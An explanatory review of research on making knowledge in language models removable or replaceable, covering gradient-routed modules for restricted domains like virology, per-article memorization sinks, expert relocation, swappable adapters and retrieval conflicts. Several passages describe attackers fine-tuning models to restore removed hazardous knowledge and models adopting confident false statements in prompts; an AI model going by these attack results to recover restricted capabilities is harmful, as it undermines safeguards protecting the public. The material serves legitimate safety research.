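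Some knowledge of Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. With the reserved weights deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

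### Wikipedia without biology

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Each article got only one label, taken from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so an article about a disease could count as medicine and still contain a lot of biology.

The experiment compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. SGTM left the model worse at predicting biology than either filter did. On the neighbouring subjects, the SGTM model did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. It apparently kept much of the medicine and chemistry while learning less biology from the articles on those subjects. SGTM needed about 6% more compute to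 reach the same performance on general subjects.

The researchers then retrained each model on biology until it predicted the subject as well as an unfiltered model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The result for RMU fits earlier evidence that this kind of unlearning is shallow. SGTM's small lead over the weak filter may mean little, because the SGTM model was also slightly worse at everything else when retraining began. When the researchers started from a weakly filtered model with the same general performance, the two models recovered at nearly the same rate in the later stages.

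These models were too small to get a meaningful score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so the evidence comes only from measuring how well they predict text. Removal also can't stop a user from pasting the missing information into the prompt.

### A switch for every article

Reserving weights for biology works because biology is one large category, but a publisher or a patient might want to remove a single document. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried strict gradient masking on this problem. They repeated 100 children's stories 128 times among 20,000 others and let the repeated stories change only a set of "memorisation neurons". The model became worse at predicting new stories because most of its neurons had learned nothing from the repeated ones. Deleting the memorisation neurons damaged it further, since the other neurons had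 adapted to working alongside them.

In an alternative method, memorization sinks, a set of shared neurons learns from every story. Each story also activates its own selection of extra neurons, the sinks. Training repeatedly reinforces anything in the shared neurons that is useful for many stories, but the exact wording of one story keeps getting overwritten there by training on others. The wording lasts longer in the sinks because each sink is active for fewer stories. Once the sinks can predict the story, little error remains to train its wording into the shared neurons.

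In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and new ones. The models still predicted new stories about as well as an ordinarily trained model, but some memorised text remained.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended the idea to the roughly 6 million articles in Wikipedia. Each layer of their billion-parameter model has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks. For each article, a random number generator seeded with the article's title picks 100 sinks. Two articles have on average 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks in common, so each article has a nearly separate set without the model needing 600 million neurons per layer.

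To test removal, the researchers switched off an article's sinks, switched on those of the most similar article instead, and asked the model to fill in facts. The model lost most of the facts that had appeared only in the removed article. It kept those that also appeared elsewhere and some that it could infer from other articles. A model retrained without the article behaved in almost the same way. Gradient ascent and NPO, two standard unlearning methods, damaged the model's knowledge of facts in similar articles about as fast as they removed the intended facts.

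Of these models, this one comes closest to an encyclopedia with separate entries, but the same fact can appear in more than one entry. Switching off the sinks for the article on Keir Starmer wouldn't stop the model from naming him as prime minister, because the article on the United Kingdom names him too. Each question also requires switching on the right article's sinks, and in the main tests the researchers specified which article that was.

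Switching off a set of sinks leaves the weights in place, which is fine for a company that runs the model itself. Before publishing the weights, the company would have to delete the neurons. Each neuron is shared by about 75,000 articles, so deleting one article's set would remove, on average, a little over 1% of the sinks belonging to each of the others. One deletion would probably do little harm, but thousands of removal requests would use up the whole pool. The experiments tested switching rather than deletion, so they don't show how many requests the model could handle.

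### Several domains in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted one model that a company could configure differently for different users. A biosecurity laboratory might get virology but not cybersecurity, for example. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small MLP blocks next to the ordinary one in each layer, with one for every restricted domain. If E₁ is the ordinary block and E₂ to E_N are the added ones, the layer's output for an input h is

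E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

Each m is 1 if its domain is on and 0 if it is off. A module consists of the added blocks for one domain across all layers, and the core is everything else, including the attention weights and E₁. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no router, because the label on the training data determines which module is active.

Two probabilities control the training:

- **On text from a restricted domain**, the core and that domain's module make the prediction together. The module always learns from it. The core learns from it with probability p_as, which was 0.5 in the main experiments.
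- **On general text**, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. With probability p_cr, set to 0.2, one randomly chosen module takes part as well.

The first probability, p_as, sets how strictly the model separates the domains. The core learns nothing directly from virology papers if p_as is 0, and learns from all of them if p_as is 1. The second probability prepares the core to work with or without modules.

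### Reading the compute ratio

A small difference in prediction error can represent a lot of training, because a model improves more and more slowly as training goes on. Roland and co-workers therefore report how much of a normal training run would give the same result. Let L(s) be the loss of an ordinary model, trained on all the data, after s steps. If a model has loss ℓ on some domain and the ordinary model finishes with loss ℓ₀, the compute ratio is

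CR = L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(ℓ₀)

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps. If a GRAM model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did at step 61,000, its ratio for virology is 0.61. The ratio should be about 1 for a domain the model keeps.

The first test of GRAM used 2 million synthetic children's stories with 48 topics. Four topics got their own modules, and the other 44 made up the general data. With the module for alien encounters on, the model scored 0.99 on stories about aliens, the same as a model trained on filtered data that included them. It scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never trained on them.

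These results are consistent with the topic having been removed, because most of a story about a deadline consists of ordinary grammar, familiar characters and common plot turns, which the model learns from the other topics. The filtered model reaches 0.65 with this general knowledge alone, so only the improvement from there to 1 depends on training on stories about deadlines.

The models' stories make the difference clearer. In one prompt, a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise outside. With the alien module on, the GRAM model had him meet a small, glowing alien. When the module was off, the story was still coherent, but he found tiny robots working in the fields instead.

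The table gives averages across configurations, and its last column shows results on the removed topics after brief retraining on them. GRAM's model was slightly weaker in general, and results vary between runs, so its score of 0.61 doesn't mean it removed more than filtering could.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
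| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The LoRA method trains a core on general stories only, freezes it, and adds one adapter for each restricted topic. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, makes a finished model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The topics removed with MaxEnt came back almost completely, while those removed with GRAM came back no more than they did in the filtered models.

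The researchers also varied the two probabilities. Raising p_as from 0 to 1 improved the score on kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but also raised the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With p_cr at 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with all the modules off and 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never processed general text. With p_cr at 1, the core came to depend on an active module, and its score with all of them off fell to 0.79.

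### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four restricted domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general data included papers from other fields in the same format, so that a model wouldn't score low on virology just because it was unfamiliar with scientific papers.

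GRAM performed about as well as filtering on general text, on the domains that were kept and on the domains that were removed. GRAM produced all five configurations the researchers compared from one training run, whereas filtering needed five. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed domain, to imitate an attacker with limited resources. This mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal, while GRAM resisted the fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. An attacker with much more data could partly restore a domain even in a filtered model.

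LoRA adapters did as well as GRAM modules in this experiment, but they were harder to combine. Turning on all four adapters lowered performance in every domain. With all four GRAM modules on, the virology score was the same as with the virology module alone, although the model had never trained with all four active. One training run with four GRAM modules therefore gives 16 usable configurations. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why the modules combine better.

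Another test removed the labels from half of the training data. GRAM handled unlabelled batches by activating and training the core and every module, while the filter and the LoRA method treated them as general text. With all the restricted domains switched off, GRAM scored 0.60 on those domains, compared with 0.85 for each of the other two methods. It scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99.

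This is the strongest argument for GRAM over filtering, since no company has perfect labels for trillions of tokens. But the researchers chose the unlabelled half at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as a dangerous method described in everyday language. If it misses nearly all documents of one kind, there may be too few labelled examples for the module to absorb the knowledge in the rest. In their summary, Roland and colleagues list such errors among the questions they want to study next.

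The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the amount of data with model size. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between kept and removed domains widened as the models grew. A small model mostly learns general language from any text, including virology papers. A larger one also learns more of what is specific to virology, so it loses more when the module is removed. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

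The widening gap is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, larger models were still better at the removed domains than smaller ones, so a developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of danger can't assume that removing the same module will be enough at every size.

GRAM also has limits that more training data wouldn't fix. If a restricted ability overlaps heavily with one the developer wants to keep, no method can separate them cleanly. The experiments measured only how well the models predict text, which is a good but incomplete guide to what they can do. Nobody has worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant, which requires further training that might mix the domains together again. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in its production models.

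### Moving knowledge in a finished model

SGTM and GRAM have to be in place before training starts, which rules them out for every model that already exists. REX, the method that Jin and colleagues compared with nine unlearning methods, tries to get around this in mixture-of-experts models. Its name stands for "relocating into removable experts", and it works as follows:

1. **Copy some experts.** In each layer, the developer finds the eight experts that the router uses much more often for hazardous text than for general text. She adds a copy of each and weakens the originals, in Qwen3.5's case by half for biology.
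2. **Separate the training.** She continues training on both kinds of text. Among the experts, only the new ones can learn from hazardous text, and only the original ones can learn from general text. On general text, the router can't select the new experts at all, so the original ones have to manage without them.
3. **Separate the routing.** Two extra loss terms push the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.
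4. **Remove the new experts and clean up.** She applies a light round of RMU to what is left.
5. **Reattach, fine-tune and remove again.** She puts the new experts back for ordinary fine-tuning, so that most of what the model learns about the hazardous subject goes into them. She then removes them from the public version and keeps them in the version for approved users.

On Qwen3.5, these were the scores on the biology questions in WMDP:

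| Stage | With the new experts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 83.2% |
| After relocation | 81.8% | 62.9% |
| After the RMU clean-up | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 81.7% | 42.8% |

Removing the new experts from the cleaned-up model lowers its score from 80.8% to 32.4%, and Jin and co-workers conclude that the experts store the hazardous knowledge. But in the row above, the model still scored 62.9% without the new experts before the clean-up, so much of the knowledge must have been in the remaining weights. Relocation and removal account for about 20 points of the total drop from 83.2%, and the RMU clean-up accounts for the other 30. The new experts probably restore so much of the score after the clean-up partly because they let biology text bypass the experts that RMU disrupted.

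The relocation did move some biology knowledge into the new experts. In Intern-S2, another of the three models tested, removing the new experts before the clean-up left a biology score of 64.3%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it almost unchanged, at 78.9%. Relocation also made the RMU pass more effective. The same pass on the original Qwen3.5, without relocation, lowered its score only to 41.6%.

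Fine-tuning restored about 10 points in Qwen3.5, far fewer than after RMU alone. It restored more in Intern-S2, raising the score from 29.6% to 55.0%. Both results depend on having the new experts attached during fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the public version of Qwen3.5 directly, its score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly what it was before the RMU pass. Intern-S2 likewise returned to 64.6%. In these two models, ordinary training seems to have undone the RMU pass and left only the effect of removing the experts.

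Anyone who downloads the public version can only fine-tune it without the missing experts, so 63.0% is the more relevant figure for an open model. That is well below the 84.0% that the original model reached after the same training, but still far from removal. Removal worked better for cybersecurity questions, on which Qwen3.5 scored 28.2% after the clean-up and 35.9% after direct fine-tuning, compared with 55.3% for the original model with the same training.

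Removing biology also removed a lot of the model's legitimate knowledge. On the ten biology and health subjects in the MMLU benchmark, Qwen3.5's score fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its average on the other subjects fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. Fine-tuning raised the biology and health score to 72.8%. The same RMU pass without relocation did much less harm in Intern-S2, which scored 85.8% on these subjects with that method and 68.2% with REX. This suggests that removing the experts takes out real knowledge of biology, a loss that legitimate users of the public version, such as medical students, would notice.

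### From removal to replacement

Developers can make a whole domain removable if they choose it before training and can label a fair share of the relevant text. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing it leaves a model close to one that never trained on the domain. REX shows that developers can also choose the domain after training, but this is much less effective.

None of these experiments replaced a deleted module with a corrected one. For British politics, that would mean deleting the module, training a new one on up-to-date text and attaching it to the same core. This might take a reasonable amount of compute, since each restricted domain in the main GRAM experiment made up only 0.25% of the training data. But a GRAM module and its core adjust to each other as they train together, while a replacement would have to fit a core that had already finished training. The success of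 the LoRA adapters, which also had to fit a frozen core, suggests that this could work.

Replacing a whole module would be an inefficient way to correct one fact. If one module held everything the model knew about British politics, every change of prime minister would require deleting it and training a new one, which might lose details that the old one had right.

The core is a bigger obstacle. In the GRAM experiments, it learned enough from general text to predict much of a removed domain. For virology, what it learned was mostly the language of science, which is harmless. For British politics, it would also learn the name of the prime minister, because news, biographies and travel guides published before July 2026 mention Starmer. A new module could push the answer towards Burnham, but the core would still contain the old answer.

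## Attaching and exchanging separately trained parts

A developer who didn't plan for removable parts can still train parts separately and attach them to a finished model, called the base model. Of current methods, this comes closest to replacing one volume of an encyclopedia with a newer one. The parts range from experts with billions of parameters, each trained on a whole field of text, to half-megabyte adapters that each cover one Wikipedia passage.

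### Experts for whole fields

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) replaced every MLP block in a transformer with eight parallel experts, one for each source of text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit. Each expert trained only on documents from its own source, while the attention layers trained on all of them.

When the model is in use, the text usually comes without a label. The system therefore weighs the experts by how well each has predicted the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the weight of expert j is

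g_j = P(text so far | expert j) · P(j) / Σ_i P(text so far | expert i) · P(i)

where P(j) is a starting estimate of how common that kind of text is. If a legal and a medical expert start out equal, and the legal one gave the text three times the probability that the medical one did, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

Gururangan and colleagues added a field by copying the expert that best fitted the new text and training only the copy, for at most an hour on eight GPUs. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Adding eight experts to their largest model lowered its average perplexity on the new kinds of text from 17.0 to 12.5, while its perplexity on the original kinds stayed at 13.4. Ordinary further training on new text made a model steadily worse at predicting the original kinds.

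Gururangan and colleagues tested removing experts from a smaller model. Its average perplexity on a field was 18.2 with that field's expert and 28.5 without it, compared with 30.6 for a model that had never trained on the field. Removing the expert took away most of what the model had learned about the field, but the shared attention layers had learned from the same text, so Gururangan and colleagues do not guarantee that the rest is gone.

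Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, closed that gap by freezing everything the experts share. They designed the system for organisations such as hospitals and publishers, which may want to contribute to a model without handing over their data and to be able to withdraw later. It works as follows:

1. **Train a public model.** The developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of public web text.
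2. **Train an expert privately.** Each data owner copies the public model's MLP blocks and trains the copy on her own data. The frozen original runs beside it as a second expert, and she also trains a vector r_i that helps to decide which of the two handles each token.
3. **Join the experts.** The developer collects the experts and their vectors. For a token with internal vector x, expert i gets the score r_i · x plus a small negative constant, and the four experts with the highest scores process the token.

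The frozen original keeps the experts compatible. Without it, a four-expert model's average score on 24 tests fell from 46.7 to 38.8, only slightly above the public model's 36.9. The full eight-expert model averaged 52.4 on 31 tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining separately trained models. Keeping the data apart still lowers performance. An ordinary mixture of experts, trained on all the data together with twice the compute, scored 51.5, compared with 47.8 for the four-expert version.

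To withdraw, an owner has the developer delete her expert and its vector. No other weights were trained on the owner's articles, so deleting the expert removes the articles' influence. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly changed its results on the other tests. But Shi and colleagues had also taken news out of the public text before training, which most developers wouldn't do. If a newspaper withdrew its expert from a model whose public text still included news, the model would keep what it had learned from other websites that copied or repeated the newspaper's articles.

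An expert can also leak its training data while attached. Given the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents, the model with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on them. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data add formal privacy protection during training.

Each expert has more than 4 billion parameters and trains on 50 billion tokens. Training one could make sense for adding a publisher's archive, but not for updating a single fact, such as who is prime minister.

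### A module for each document

*Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (Caccia, Ansell and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller part, a rank-16 LoRA adapter for a single document. Training an adapter to predict each next token in the document works poorly, because the document has so little text that the model soon memorises the wording without learning to answer questions about the content.

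Instead, they trained each adapter to imitate the effect of having the document in the prompt. A language model first writes summaries of a passage C, or questions and answers about it. The frozen base model then processes this new text, S, twice, once with the passage in its prompt and once with only the adapter, whose weights are θ. Training adjusts θ to minimise

KL(p(S | C) ‖ p(S; θ)) + Σ_l ‖h_l(C) − h_l(θ)‖₁ / ‖h_l(C)‖₁

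The first term measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. The second compares the internal vectors h at every layer l, which gives each part of the adapter a more direct training signal.

The modules were tested on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 tokens, on which guessing scores 25%. Without access to the text, Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.8%. It scored 27.0% with an adapter trained on the text by next-token prediction and 39.0% with one trained by distillation. Adding a second adapter, trained on other documents to answer this kind of question, raised the distilled adapter's score to 59.1%, although the second adapter scored 39.3% by itself. With retrieved passages and a similar question-answering adapter, the model scored 62.2%. Adding the document's module to these raised the score to 66.3%, so the modules worked best as a supplement to the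 text.

Deleting a document's module removes what the module added without affecting any other document. Adding a new document requires some generated text and 1,500 short training steps. However, the researchers told the system which document each question was about, whereas a user asking who the prime minister is won't name the article that contains the answer.

### Thousands of tiny experts

Yue, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection*, automated that choice. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 27,613 short Wikipedia passages and kept the base model frozen. While the model writes, the system measures its uncertainty about the next token as the entropy of its predictions,

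H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. When H is above 2.0, about the level of an even choice between seven tokens, a keyword search finds the three passages that best match the text so far. The system adds their adapters to the weights and keeps them there until the next uncertain token.

The adapters change only the last MLP block. This saves time because everything the attention layers computed for earlier tokens remains valid. But the adapters add the new fact after the layers where the model recalls and combines facts, so it can change the next word but not the earlier computation.

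Updates take very little compute. Training an adapter for a new passage takes about ten seconds on one A100 GPU, and removing an old one means deleting its file and its entry in the search index.

The evidence that the adapters supply facts is weak. On 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, Llama 3.2 1B gave exactly the right answer 18.0% of the time with adapters chosen by search and 17.0% with the passages in its prompt, a difference of three questions. Choosing the adapters at random lowered the result by only one question, to 17.7%, though a score that allows partial credit fell more, from 25.5% to 24.1%. Keeping only a hundredth of the adapters also gave 17.7%.

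Yue and colleagues conclude that choosing the right adapter matters. But if adapters for the wrong passages help almost as much as the right ones, most of the benefit probably comes from something all the adapters share, such as practice at giving short answers. Choosing when to attach them mattered more, since keeping them attached all the time lowered the score to 12.0%.

### A second model as the memory

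*MeMo* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model on the new documents. A large, frozen base model queries the small one in ordinary text, so the method doesn't touch the base model's internals.

Another language model turns the documents into questions and answers. It extracts facts, combines related ones and rewrites questions that make no sense without the source. It also writes questions that link several documents and, to counter the reversal curse, questions that describe a person or thing and ask for the name. The memory model trains on these pairs without seeing the documents. When a user asks a question, the large model queries the memory model in up to 16 rounds. It breaks the question into smaller ones, uses the replies to identify the person or thing involved, and then asks for details.

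The table compares MeMo with the best of three retrieval systems, which search the documents and put the results in the prompt. The questions in NarrativeQA are about books and film scripts, those in MuSiQue are about linked facts from Wikipedia, and those in BrowseComp-Plus are about obscure facts that take extensive research to find.

| Test and large model | No documents | Best retrieval | MeMo | Right documents supplied |
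|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA, Qwen2.5 32B | 5.4% | 21.4% | 26.9% | 51.4% |
| NarrativeQA, Gemini 3 Flash | 26.6% | 26.6% | 53.6% | 60.4% |
| MuSiQue, Qwen2.5 32B | 17.0% | 42.2% | 48.3% | 62.8% |
| MuSiQue, Gemini 3 Flash | 41.8% | 57.0% | 60.2% | 73.0% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 56.1% | 54.2% | 79.7% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 88.3% |

MeMo's largest lead over retrieval was on NarrativeQA with Gemini, partly because retrieval did no better there than giving Gemini no documents at all. On the other tests, the two approaches scored within about six points of each other.

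Building the memory takes a lot of compute. For just the ten books and scripts in the NarrativeQA test, the system wrote almost 1.3 million questions and answers, which took about 200 GPU-hours, and training took another 150. When new documents arrive, the developer can retrain the memory on everything, or train a second memory on the new documents and merge the two sets of weights. In a test with two halves of NarrativeQA, merging saved a third of the training compute but cut accuracy from 26.9% to 15.8% with Qwen and from 53.6% to 34.5% with Gemini. With Qwen, the merged memory scored below the best retrieval system, which reached 21.4%, although Quek and colleagues write that it still beat every retrieval system.

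### When the base model changes

Companies replace their base models often, and most attached parts don't fit the next one. *Heirloom* (2026) describes the problem for phones that store a personal adapter. An adapter for Qwen3-1.7B takes up 35 megabytes and attaches to matrices in each of the model's layers. The next base model has fewer layers, and three-quarters of them use a different kind of attention with different matrices, so parts of the old adapter have nothing to attach to. The new model also has a larger vocabulary, with different numbers for the tokens.

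Matching shapes wouldn't be enough either. Suppose that a layer's vector has two numbers. The first is large for the British government, and the second pushes the answer towards "Burnham". An adapter whose matrix BA has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the model names Burnham. Suppose that a new model behaves identically but stores the two numbers in the opposite order. It represents the British government as (0, 1), which the adapter turns into (0, 0), so the adapter has no effect. Nothing makes two training runs arrange thousands of such numbers in the same way.

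*Prometheus Mind* (2026) shows how a frozen model can react to signals that don't match its own. Adding averaged vectors for a fact had no effect. Replacing the vectors in a late layer made the model repeat the word "Mark" over and over. A trained injector was right on all the facts in its training data and none of the others.

In some newer designs, both the input and the output depend on the base model. The memory network in *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) takes a vector from the base model's last layer and returns a score for every token in that model's vocabulary, so a new base model could invalidate both.

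Researchers have proposed several ways to carry an adapter over:

- **Reuse it unchanged.** This is possible when the new model is an updated version of the old one with the same structure. It costs almost nothing, but *ReLoRA* (2026) warns that it may miss how the changes to the base interact with the adapter.
- **Train a copy.** Trans-LoRA, one of two methods that *GRAFT* (2026) describes, trains a new adapter to imitate the old one on generated data.
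- **Plan ahead.** LoRA-X, the other method in that comparison, restricts an adapter during its original training so that it can later be projected onto another model. It can't help with adapters that already exist.
- **Translate the weights.** *Cross-LoRA* (2025) converts an adapter without data or further training, and reports strong transfer between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

Adapters of this kind often teach a task, such as tagging films, and an approximate copy of a task adapter can still be useful. An adapter that teaches a fact has to produce the right name, so success with tasks doesn't show that the adapter would still produce "Burnham" after being moved. Retraining the adapters is safer if the developer has kept the source documents. For the 27,613 Wikipedia passages, that would take about 77 GPU-hours with a 1-billion-parameter base model, and more with a larger one.

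A part that communicates in text avoids the problem. Quek and colleagues trained each memory once and used it with both Qwen and Gemini, although the two models come from different companies and Gemini's weights are private. Accuracy was 12 to 27 points higher with Gemini. Some of that gain came from Gemini's existing knowledge, but the gain was still 12 points on BrowseComp-Plus, where Gemini had almost no relevant knowledge. But the large model has to query the memory for each fact and read the reply, and can't use the memory during its own computation.

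### Several parts at once

When two adapters attach to the same matrix W, an input x produces

Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

The second adapter affects the model's output on the first adapter's subject unless A₂x is close to zero for inputs on that subject. Separate training doesn't ensure this, because neither adapter was trained on the other's documents. This may be why the LoRA adapters in the GRAM experiments combined poorly.

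*Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) traces such conflicts to the last layers of the network and rejects the common assumption that the effects of adapters simply add up. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) found little destructive interference among 20 merged adapters, but its method reweights them for each input and gives unrelated adapters almost no weight. The results are compatible if interference depends mostly on how well the system excludes irrelevant adapters.

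A module can also interfere with the model's use of its prompt. Caccia and colleagues tested this with questions about the medical records of fictional patients. The model scored 79.0% with a patient's records in the prompt, but 75.3% when they also attached the module for those records. Adding an adapter trained to use modules together with text raised the score to 80.3%.

A model may also fail to combine related facts stored in separate adapters. Suppose one adapter stores the fact that Burnham is prime minister and another stores his wife's name. A theoretical argument in *Position* (2025) suggests that a model with both attached can't name the prime minister's wife in a single step. The second adapter responds to "Burnham", but the question doesn't contain his name. If that adapter also stores the names of other people's wives, it favours each name equally, so it can't pick out the right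 one. The argument also applies to some methods that use a router to choose or weight adapters. The model may get around the problem by first writing down "Burnham", as with the chained questions that edited models get wrong.

One way to reduce interference is to penalise each new adapter for responding to the same input directions as earlier ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests this penalty with a growing stack of adapters that all stay active. The penalty makes sense for unrelated facts, but an adapter for Burnham's successor has to respond to the same question as the adapter for Burnham, so the penalty would hinder the update. The developer would do better to detach the old adapter.

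### Which answer wins

She can't detach "Starmer", because that answer is in the base model. An attached part can only compete with it. Suppose that the base model's final score for "Starmer" is 5 higher than its score for "Burnham", and ignore all other names. A part adds d to Burnham's score, and the router gives the part a weight w between 0 and 1. The probability of "Burnham" is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − wd))

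Without the part, P is 0.7%. With d = 8, P is 95% at full weight but only 27% at half weight. Doubling d would restore the 95% at half weight, but it would also make the part more likely to put "Burnham" into an answer about who was prime minister in 2025.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on the router, and the routers in these systems don't choose experts by how recent their information is. In DEMix, the expert that best predicts the text so far gets the most weight. If a user pastes in a sentence about "Prime Minister Keir Starmer", an expert trained on last year's news will predict it better than one trained on this year's, so it will have more influence on the answer. In FlexOlmo, a newspaper could replace its old expert with a new one, which should help with questions that read like news. But the frozen public expert, which the router also uses often, would still give Starmer's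 name a higher probability, and a question in a travel guide or a spreadsheet might not reach the news expert at all.

The uncertainty test that Yue and colleagues use is poorly suited to outdated facts. A model that gives "Starmer" a probability of 95% and "Burnham" the other 5% has an entropy of about 0.2, far below the threshold of 2.0, so the system never searches for the adapter about Burnham. Lowering the threshold might not help much, because Elbadry and colleagues found that standard measures of uncertainty barely distinguish outdated facts from current ones.

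With MeMo, the memory could return "Andy Burnham", but the large model would have to use that answer over its own. The memory is also a pretrained model, so its new training would have to override its old answers. Quek and colleagues checked that the large models did much worse without the documents, so their tests mostly measure how well MeMo adds knowledge rather than how well it replaces old knowledge.

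Research on supplied text suggests that replacing a fact is harder than adding one. According to earlier work cited in *TokenMem* (2026), models sometimes follow the text they receive and sometimes their stored knowledge, with no reliable pattern. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) tested models that process images and text, with the relevant information in the prompt. The models did significantly worse on facts that had changed since their training than on facts that were new to them. When the researchers trained the models on the facts instead, the changed ones were generally easier to learn, perhaps because the models had already learned about the people and things involved. This is some reason to update a changed fact with a trained part rather than a note in the prompt, as long as the system attaches that part.

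The wording of an update also affects whether a model uses it. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) studied models that were given both an outdated text and its correction. The models often repeated the outdated fact, and were more likely to use a correction that named the question it affected. An update stating that Burnham is prime minister may therefore change a model's answer about who is prime minister but not its answer about who chairs the cabinet.

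The next change of prime minister would be simpler in one respect, because the developer could replace the part that names Burnham with one that names his successor, without having to overcome anything the base model had learned about Burnham in office. But whenever the system failed to select the new part, the model would name Starmer, who by then would be two prime ministers out of date.

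## Keeping facts in a store outside the network

An editor can also store a new fact as text the model can read, instead of training it into an expert or an adapter. Correcting the prime minister's name then means changing a line of text. The model still has to look up the fact when it is relevant and use it instead of what its weights hold.

### Text fetched into the prompt

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search system finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. If the search finds an article about Burnham taking office, the model has "Burnham" in its prompt and "Starmer" in its weights, and it could answer with either.

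*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how often five models follow a false statement in the prompt over what they learned in training. The test used 450 questions, such as who directed a film, each preceded by a confident false sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the model first answered the question itself and then saw the sentence as a new source, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. The false sentences were less effective when the subject was famous. In this second setting, Llama 4 Maverick accepted 84.6% of the false answers about the least-known subjects but 53.8% of those about the best-known.

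The wording of the prompt mattered even more. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence only 6–71% of the time, depending on the model.

These figures are encouraging for updates, since a current model will usually accept a plain statement that Burnham is prime minister. But the statements the models accepted were false, so they would presumably accept an outdated article just as readily, and a search for the British prime minister will find many pages from 2025. Earlier studies that Jeripity Venkata reviews found that when retrieved passages disagree, models tend to follow the one that matches their training, which here would be the one naming Starmer. The questions were also about stable facts, and models may respond differently to a change of office-holder.

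RAG can disturb other answers too. In one reviewed study, putting an irrelevant passage before a question made models disregard their learned answer over 60% of the time. *Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on five sets of factual questions, adding five Wikipedia passages to each prompt. With these passages, Mistral 7B's average score rose from 32.1 to 33.4, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 33.2 to 30.3.

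Researchers don't yet know how a model chooses between its prompt and its weights when they conflict. Some attention heads seem to favour one or the other, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work in which heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. Adjusting one head is therefore an unreliable way to make a model favour its prompt. Researchers can also read the choice from a model's activations and steer it, but *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) notes that an unmodified model may not use those activations to choose.

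### Training a model to look facts up

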